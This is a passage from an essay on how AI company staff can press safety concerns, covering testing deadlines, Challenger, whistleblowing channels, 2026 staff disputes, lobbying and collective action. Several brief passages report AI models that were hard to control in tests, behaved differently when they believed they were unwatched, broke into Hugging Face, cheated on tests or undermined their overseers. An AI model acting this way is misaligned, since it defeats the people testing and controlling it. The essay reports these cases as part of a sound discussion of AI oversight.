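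She can make the inference in her second step more precise. Suppose her team can make 500 automated attempts a week to get dangerous instructions out of the model, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The chance of at least one success is then about 39% after one week (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and about 86% after four (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). She should say that the one-in-a-thousand rate is a guess, but the calculation still lets the committee see that a clean result on Friday would be weak evidence of safety.

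Her manager may have a good answer. If he offers to rent four times as many machines, her team can make all 2,000 attempts by Friday, and she should drop that part of her objection. The biology test still needs 15 days, because more machines won't help the two specialists read faster. The head of safety might then propose releasing the model on time, with a filter that blocks questions about dangerous biology until the specialists finish. If the tester can confirm that the filter works, she has most of what she wanted without a delay. If her manager only thanks her and promises to think about it, she should go to the next person that day.

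Whatever happens, her written report to the committee should list the tests her team didn't finish. That takes one sentence, and without it the committee might approve the release believing the model had passed.

### What makes advocacy conscientious

An employee who follows every step can still raise a concern badly if she doesn't understand the issue. In this case, understanding it means reading the framework itself and asking the biology specialists whether they could work faster. When she lacks the expertise to judge something, she should say so and find someone who has it.

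She also has to be honest about facts that weaken her case. If an earlier model passed the same biology test easily, she should tell the committee. To be fair to her colleagues, she should tell her manager before she goes over his head, and she shouldn't accuse him of greed when he may be passing on an order he dislikes. She should also get a junior colleague's permission before repeating what he told her in private.

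An employee who raises a safety concern should decide in advance what would change her mind and tell the people she is trying to persuade. Otherwise she can meet each answer with a new objection, and they will reasonably conclude that nothing would satisfy her.

How far a tester presses a concern should depend on how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and whether anyone could undo it. For a misleading chart in a public report, an email and perhaps a reminder are enough. If a safeguard against biological weapons is broken, she should call a director within days, even if that annoys everyone above her. If she presses minor problems as hard as serious ones, people will probably have stopped listening by the time she reports a serious one.

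### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the boosters. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and the overnight forecast was below freezing. NASA managers attacked the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately, and one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

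Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger, later testified that contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the night before this one the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. They couldn't, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

An AI company reverses the burden of proof in the same way if its executives ask the tester whether she has found anything dangerous. She hasn't, because she has had only a week to look. If the company has promised to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, she can point to that promise and ask the executives to keep it.

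The engineers also made their case less well than they could have. They concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, and because some of those had launched in warm weather, temperature didn't seem to matter much. They had data on the undamaged flights too, but left it out because it looked uninteresting. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster included those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

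The commission also found that their objection had not reached the officials who made the final decision to launch. Someone in the tester's position should therefore check that her objection has reached the committee, rather than assume that her manager passed it on.

### The channels that companies publish

OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in 2024 and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. The policy bans retaliation against people who raise concerns. In its Preparedness Framework, the company says that any employee can use the policy to report a possible breach of the framework, and promises to track and investigate such reports.

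In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. The officer and the chief executive decide on releases together, so a tester who thinks a release breaks the policy might be complaining to one of the two people who approved it.

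Google DeepMind's staff must follow Google's Code of Conduct, which directs them to raise concerns with managers, human resources, the ethics and compliance team or a helpline, and bans retaliation. Google wrote the code to address many kinds of misconduct across a very large company, and it is not a procedure for disputes about whether a model is safe to release.

There are few outside assessments of these channels, and they go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can check a published policy for gaps, but they still can't tell how many people use a hotline or what happens to them afterwards.

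Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required the largest developers, at a minimum, to give staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. This probably covers the tester but not the recruiter. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates, which are of little use to someone with eight days, and must share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

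The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has a more developed procedure. An employee who disagrees with one of the agency's positions on a safety matter first discusses it informally, and can then file a differing professional opinion. A manager appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision, normally including someone from a list the employee suggests. The panel and the employee agree on a precise statement of her concern, and the panel then investigates and reports. A senior official decides in writing, and she can appeal to the agency's top managers.

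This usually takes months. The agency also has a quicker procedure, called non-concurrence. An employee asked to approve a document can decline and attach her reasons, which go with the document to whoever signs it. An AI company could easily adopt this procedure, and it would suit the tester well because the committee would have to read her objection before voting.

The NRC is a regulator with no product to sell, so its managers have less reason than an AI company's managers to resent a delay. Even so, some employees who had used these procedures reported in a 2018 internal study that they had suffered for it. If an AI company copied the forms without protecting the people who filled them in, employees would probably submit few objections.

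### What happens to people who speak up

In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris reported three studies, using field data and experiments, of how managers respond to employees who speak up. Managers saw employees who called for changes in how things were done as less loyal and more threatening than those who sought to preserve or strengthen existing practice. Partly for that reason, they rated the employees who called for change as worse performers and were less inclined to back their ideas.

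A safety objection is nearly always a challenge. The tester can reduce the penalty by truthfully presenting her request as a way to help the company keep a promise it has already made. But she shouldn't describe fixing a serious gap in the testing as a small improvement to the schedule. The penalty may be smaller at AI companies, which Burris didn't study, because many managers there say they want to hear about dangers.

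Companies seem to benefit from hearing complaints from their staff. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from over 900 listed American companies, using records from a firm that runs reporting hotlines. Companies whose use of these systems was one standard deviation higher tended to have about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

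The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. Most of the reports concerned ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or fraud, which a company can investigate and settle, whereas the tester's concern is about a risk that might never materialise. Still, the finding is a useful reply to an executive who thinks few hotline reports mean all is well.

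Software engineers often see a problem and can't get anyone to fix it. For *It's about Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had at work. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many lacked the power to resolve them, and some stayed quiet because they needed the salary or a visa. The sample was not random, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. But if well-paid engineers often lack power on their own, the tester has good reason to look before Tuesday for colleagues who share her worry.

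### The disputes of autumn 2026

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have recently asked for much more than three weeks. Six people told reporters for an Irish Times article (2026) that some AI workers urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying.

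Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were accepted safety standards. This was a considerable concession, but it depended on what other companies did. Both companies also feared that agreeing to slow down together could break competition law.

By 24 November, when Axios described the disputes over unreleased models, staff were arguing about whether anyone could control the next generation. Some researchers thought people would always outsmart and control the models, according to Wright, while those who wanted to halt training thought the companies had crossed a critical threshold. IBTimes UK reported that sources described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control. The researchers also disagreed with one another, so Mint's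 *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* probably oversimplifies the dispute by presenting it as one between worried workers and managers intent on keeping their place in the race.

The dispute also affects what the tester should ask for. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Wright quotes, wrote in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. If he is right, a model might behave well throughout a four-week test as easily as a one-week test. The tester would then do better to ask for a different kind of test, or for limits on what the model can do in case the tests are wrong.

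Both companies told Axios that they might slow down, but neither named a model it would withhold or a result that would make it stop. Shortly after the listing, Dario Amodei had promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Staff can make that promise more useful by asking what evidence would make him confident and who else would check it.

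### Anthropic's draft bill

Staff may also want to object to their company's lobbying, if they find out in time. On 16 October 2026 Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the model had to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger, grave enough to cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

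Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft required a judge deciding whether to block a model to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of letting the model run.

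Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California law. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, none of the incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed had caused damage on that scale. A defender could say this shows that the bill targets only real catastrophes. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi counts it against the bill, because the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds.

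Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had published in June into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody does. He pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, a provision that even thezvi called a big improvement.

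Anthropic had particular reasons to fear that the government would abuse its powers. In 2026 the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft law "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the government's powers if she didn't trust the people using them.

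Wiblin accepts that worry but thinks Anthropic could have dealt with it better by letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that public safety wouldn't depend on one federal official. An employee who wanted to object could have asked for this change, which is specific, addresses the company's worry, and could have been agreed to quickly by the policy team. But Anthropic was promoting the draft privately, which Wiblin complains made it very hard for insiders to object. Staff who care about lobbying may have to ask for a standing rule that lets some of them read such drafts before lawmakers do.

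### Whether staff pressure has changed anything

Within days of the leak, Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law so that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed that federal law set a minimum and leave states free to pass stricter rules, InfoCom (2026) reported. His outline also included a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait.

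Public criticism very probably helped to change the position on state law, since Cimino was responding to it. Staff's role is unclear. thezvi spread the news quickly in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, partly so that employees could ask questions, and Wiblin urged them to speak up. Some may well have done so, but nobody has published evidence that this was decisive.

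It is also unclear whether staff concerns led companies to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to do so "partly" because of staff, but its wording could refer to their July letter or to their wider concerns. The companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, which would have been reason enough to pause. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model six days after the Axios report. Staff had been asking for caution since at least September, so they may have influenced him, but he gave security and alignment as his reasons and may have decided before the report appeared.

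OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in May 2024 is a clearer example of a company giving way, but it came after the press exposed them. There seems to be no public case in which internal advocacy alone demonstrably stopped or delayed the release of a major model. It may still work sometimes, because small successes, such as a manager agreeing to two more weeks of tests, are unlikely to be reported. Staff can judge better than outsiders whether their objections made a difference, because they can compare the plan before and after they objected and ask the person who changed it why.

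### When leaders are right to resist

Leaders sometimes know things that a worried employee doesn't. The committee may have learned that hospitals need the new model to find security holes that criminals are already exploiting, so a three-week delay would also endanger people. Fears can prove exaggerated, too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

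Amodei refuses a complete pause, Common Dreams reports, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. An employee who wants a pause has to answer these arguments, and she can't do that by pointing out how many of her colleagues are frightened.

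Staff pressure can also work against safety. Many employees own shares that would rise in value after a successful launch, and a product team may push as hard for an early release as the tester does for a late one. A chief executive who gave way to whichever group pushed hardest would often give way to the product team. Staff who are worried about safety also want different things, so he could not satisfy them all.

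These are good reasons to refuse a particular request, but not to ignore it. A leader who refuses should explain why the danger is smaller than the employee thinks, or why delay would be worse. An unnecessary delay may also do less harm than a dangerous release. If a company waits three weeks and finds no problem, it has lost some revenue and its customers have waited for something useful, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them. This favours the tester's first request for three weeks. She could use the same argument to ask for three more weeks indefinitely, though, so she should say at the start what test result would satisfy her.

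### Signs that it is failing

Internal advocacy seldom ends with a plain refusal. More often the employee stays busy and hopeful while nothing changes, and the people judging her from outside may be fooled as well. Several signs are worth watching for:

- People thank her without deciding anything. A manager who praises her courage and never names a date has in effect refused. She can test this by asking him in writing who will decide and when.
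- She stops receiving invitations to meetings where people discuss the release. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a reorganisation, so she should ask once. If the meetings go on without her and nobody else raises her concern, the company has removed the objection without answering it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, whatever the real reason, will have made some staff more nervous about where exclusion leads.
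- Managers keep asking for more proof. Each time she answers a question they raise another, and the release date stays the same, as it did for the Thiokol engineers.
- An exception becomes the rule. If the next two models also get a week of testing, the company has changed its policy without announcing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where managers had seen damaged O-rings so often that they came to regard the damage as normal.
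- Her concern shrinks to fit what is acceptable. She begins by asking for a three-week delay, then for one week, then for a paragraph in the published report.

The last of these is the hardest to notice, because compromise is often sensible and each step feels like progress. The tester was right to ask for less when her manager found more machines, since he had removed part of the danger. If she asks for less only because people looked annoyed, the danger is as large as before. She can compare her latest request with her first email and look for new evidence that justifies the difference. If there isn't any, she should go back to her original request and take it to someone else, with colleagues if she can find them. Repeated failure may be a reason to leave.

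## Acting together with colleagues

Acting together changes what an employee can achieve and what she risks, so it may also change what she owes. A manager can ignore an inconvenient objection from one tester or give her work to somebody else, but he can't easily do either when all twelve people on her team object.

### Why a group can owe what one person doesn't

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger strangle another. Several of them together could stop him with little danger. Held thought the group could deserve blame for doing nothing if any reasonable person could see what to do. If the right action was less obvious, she thought they could still deserve blame for failing to organise themselves to decide what to do.

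Stephanie Collins, in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), placed the duty on individuals instead. She argued that people who haven't organised have no duty as a group, because they can't decide anything together, but that each of them has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Young pointed out that people who already belong to a group have colleagues to turn to, so AI staff are better placed to take these steps than strangers on a train.

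Refusing as a group can be both safer and more effective than refusing alone. Suppose 40 people at the engineer's company can manage its largest training runs, and the company could lose two of them without delay. If she alone refuses to work on the reckless release, her manager will assign someone else and may dismiss her. If 20 people refuse, the work stops. The company might still dismiss two of them as a warning, but each of the 20 would then face a one-in-ten chance of losing their job.

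An engineer may be willing to refuse alongside 19 colleagues but not to go first. One solution is a conditional pledge. Each engineer tells a lawyer they all trust that she will refuse if at least 19 others do, and the lawyer reveals the names only once 20 engineers have pledged. If only 12 pledge, management doesn't learn who they were.

Not everyone has to lead such an effort, but somebody has to start it, and the engineer has told only her husband what she thinks. Twenty colleagues could feel the same way without knowing that the others do. At a minimum, she should tell one or two people she trusts, ask what they think, and answer honestly if an organiser asks whether she would join. If she has savings and her colleagues respect her, she owes more, perhaps writing the first draft of a letter. If she asks six people and none of them will help, she has done what this duty requires for now,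 though she still has her individual duties.

### Six forms of pressure

Colleagues usually do best to start with the mildest pressure that could work. If the company refuses, they can show that refusal to people who were undecided.

| Form | What it needs | What it risks | What it can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared questions to management | A few colleagues and a precise question, such as who cut the testing to a week | A manager's irritation | A reason and a date, on the record |
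| Signed letter | Wording that many people accept, and someone to check the signatures | Vague demands, and a list of critics for management to read | Publicity, and proof that many people are worried |
| Standing staff group | Trusted organisers, regular members and a way to talk outside company systems | Leaks, exhaustion and a reputation for disloyalty | Pressure that continues after the news moves on |
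| Union | Members who pay dues and, for official recognition, usually majority support | A long campaign, and bargaining that centres on pay | Lawyers, money and sometimes a legal right to bargain |
| Joint refusal | Enough people with scarce skills, and one clearly defined task | Dismissal, or colleagues who take over the task | A delay or an end to one project |
| Strike | Wide support, savings and a demand the company can meet | Lost pay, replacement and gaps in safety work | A large concession, quickly |

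A short strike can change company policy. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's payouts to executives accused of sexual harassment. Within a week Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Two organisers later said managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied.

If the people who monitor an AI company's models go on strike, the models keep running without them. Organisers should therefore exempt monitoring and security staff, and ask the people who train new models to stop work first.

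### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI's abilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the means to slow the whole field together. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

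A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The signers include 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Andrew Trask's slightly later count, relayed by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures a few days later.

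Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed on the first day. Some may have disagreed with the letter, while others may not have seen it or feared the consequences. The signers were unusually senior and included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist.

Both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI expected that the world would at some point need to pace AI development, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic cited its own research from the previous month, which had reached a similar conclusion. Neither company promised to slow down. The next day Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

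Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the signers had understated the danger. Their letter began by describing a better future that was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once. thezvi partly agreed, but thought blunter wording would have attracted fewer and less senior signers. Any organiser has to choose between blunter wording and broader, more senior support. A mild letter suits a group that needs to show how many people share a worry, but it does little to hold a company to anything specific.

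### What the letter caused

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with the kind of access its own employees have. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The letter's signers had asked for government action and international tools, not evaluators, so it is unclear whether the letter led to these promises. The title of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is some evidence that it did.

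The security incidents are a better explanation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face about a week before the letter appeared, and outside investigators reported on it in late August. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's promise to alarm over that attack and to Anthropic's example. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers likewise attributed the new urgency to reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. Jacob Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's promise.

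The letter probably had the smaller effect of making agreement easier. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Calling for restraint is less risky for an executive who knows that rivals' chief scientists have signed the same statement. But executives signed it too, so the companies' endorsements aren't evidence that ordinary staff forced a concession.

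By November OpenAI had further reasons to act. It had committed to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its evaluators. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

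### What the companies had delivered by December

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. It announced on 15 October that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had started working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

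These redactions can still be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR at least had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions.

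OpenAI has delivered less. On 16 November it announced pilots with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that it may publicly explain the limits on its work.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.
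- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly to inform OpenAI's own researchers.

This improves on the investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, when outside researchers had only six days on site, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. But none of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work, and none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's September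 promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Under one of the conditions, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. She should therefore not treat them as a confidential channel. Staff could jointly ask for a date by which any willing employee can speak to evaluators in private. OpenAI would find it harder to falsely claim it had met that request than to falsely claim it had provided "employee-like access", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

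### Project Maven and the return of Sam Altman

Google staff won a clearer victory in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature Google needed to win sensitive military work.

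In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The letter, the refusals and the resignations all added pressure, and the contract was small enough for Google to give up. The staff kept Google out of this work for several years, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

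OpenAI's staff showed far greater power in November 2023. On the 17th, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to all of the company's employees, and by the following week more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

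The letter worked because almost everyone signed, the demand was simple, and the signers had somewhere to go. They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman had not returned. Nobody can tell how many signed for that reason. Others may have been loyal to Altman, angry that the board had explained so little, afraid that the company would fall apart, or under pressure from colleagues.

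The episode shows that staff can overrule a board in days, but they used that power against directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors. Staff would find it harder to campaign for safety this way, because Microsoft wanted OpenAI's researchers to carry on building AI, and an employer is less likely to offer jobs to 700 people who want to slow that work down.

### The Coalition and the union drive at DeepMind

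The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is meant to last longer than the groups behind the open letters of 2018 and 2023, which formed around a single crisis. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, the Coalition began as an informal project and aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged people who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their influence there. The Coalition's own influence is hard to judge from outside because members have good reason to keep their names private.

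Some staff at Google DeepMind have tried to organise through a conventional union. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Under British law, a union with enough support can win recognition even if the employer objects, but the employer then has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The staff would still need publicity or persuasion to change what Google sells to armed forces.

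### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that worried employees who stay should organise quickly. He thought top AI researchers were so hard to replace that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen threatened to leave. If AI began to automate their work in 2027, they might never have as much bargaining power again. He suggested that they demand evaluators with full access by a fixed date, openness about how the company uses its computing power, and fairer treatment of staff accused of leaks. In his view, an organised staff could also help an honest chief executive, because outsiders would trust his promises more if employees could expose him for breaking them.

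Alexander also thinks employees could make agreements that their companies can't. Suppose Altman wants OpenAI to build a looped transformer, a kind of model that may be harder to monitor, because he expects Anthropic to build one. Staff at OpenAI could ask staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company did so. If both groups would strike, neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead. Alexander concedes that Meta or a Chinese company could still build the model.

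American workers don't need a recognised union to have legal protection when they act together. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. But the law doesn't protect everything two or more workers do that resembles labour activism. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", which normally means their interests as employees, so two people protesting together may not be protected if their cause has nothing to do with their jobs. One employee can be protected if she is trying to start group action or is raising a complaint on behalf of others.

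Alexander also says little about who counts as an employee. The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, or to exercise similar powers. The courts also exclude managers who help make company policy. Job titles don't decide who is protected, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may have protection, while one who decides her team's assignments may not. Most of the executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have no protection. The people with the most influence over a release may therefore be the easiest for a company to punish for organising.

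A strike over danger to the public probably has no protection either. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the law didn't protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because their concern was for the patients rather than their own working conditions. AI staff have a stronger case if they strike over unsafe workloads, retaliation against colleagues or the threat of automation to their own jobs. Even then, the company can usually hire permanent replacements, though it must offer the strikers their jobs back as places open up. It can't permanently replace people who strike over its violations of labour law.

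A joint refusal may be riskier than a full strike. The Board generally doesn't protect employees who decline part of their work while staying on the job and being paid. The 20 engineers who refuse to work on the release could therefore have less protection than if they all went home, even if their complaint concerned working conditions. Alexander accepts that many safety strikes would be unprotected, but he argues that scarcity and bad publicity would deter the company from firing people. That may be true of 20 people who run the largest training jobs. His argument is much less reassuring for a lone recruiter who wants to join them, and organisers should tell her so before she joins.

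The hardest legal question about Alexander's plan for agreements between companies' staff is whether they would violate antitrust law. American antitrust law exempts much of what workers do together, but unions can lose the exemption when they combine with businesses to restrict competition, as an electricians' union did in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945). If Altman and Amodei privately encouraged their staff to demand the same slowdown, a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between the companies. Alexander admits that his example may be on the edge of legality, but he expects any penalty to be weak. That expectation is optimistic, since people injured by an antitrust violation can claim three times their losses.

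Jointly asking the government to act is legally far safer than making a direct agreement with a rival's staff. The Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition between them. *Pacing the Frontier* is a joint request of this kind, though its signers may not have had antitrust law in mind. Employees who want a direct agreement should see a labour lawyer and an antitrust lawyer first.

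### Objections to organised staff

Signing a letter can make people feel that they have done enough. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson and colleagues found that people who first gave token support in public were less likely to give substantial help later than people who gave it in private. Their experiments mostly involved charities, so the results may not apply well to engineers who think their own lives are in danger. Coxon resigned six weeks after signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking each signer to agree to a next step, such as attending a meeting with management a month later.

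A second complaint is that nobody elected these employees to govern AI. A few hundred well-paid engineers, most of them in one part of California, have no special right to decide how fast the world should get new medicines. Executives weren't elected either, so this is a weak reason to leave the decision to them. It is a better reason to prefer demands that give outsiders more power over the decision, such as that the company admit evaluators or obey a public regulator. Staff who insist on their own choice of chief executive or research programme take that power for themselves, and they need a much stronger justification, such as an immediate danger.

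Organised staff may also end up defending their pay instead of safety. Labour law encourages this by giving the best protection to complaints about jobs and conditions, and Alexander himself recommends automation of researchers' jobs as a popular first issue. Fear of losing a job and fear of losing control of AI can both lead someone to oppose automated research, but generous payments to the researchers who are replaced would address only the first fear. A group that drops its objection when offered such payments was protecting its members' income. The engineer and her colleagues could guard against this by writing down, before they negotiate, which safety demands they won't trade for money. They should include at least one that would probably lower the value of their own shares, such as delaying the release until the safeguards work.

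## Taking a concern outside the company

Suppose the release committee reads the safety tester's list of unfinished tests and approves the model anyway, and the director she calls thanks her and does nothing. The company then publishes a summary of its testing that leaves out the unfinished tests. She still thinks the model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and nobody outside the company knows that her team had one week to test it instead of four.

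### When disclosure is permitted and when it is a duty

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in his textbook *Business Ethics* (1982). He had been thinking about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, and he doubted that engineers who had already warned their managers had a duty to go public. He set five conditions:

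1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
3. If he did nothing effective, she has exhausted the company's internal procedures, going to the board if necessary.
4. She has, or can get, documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
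5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

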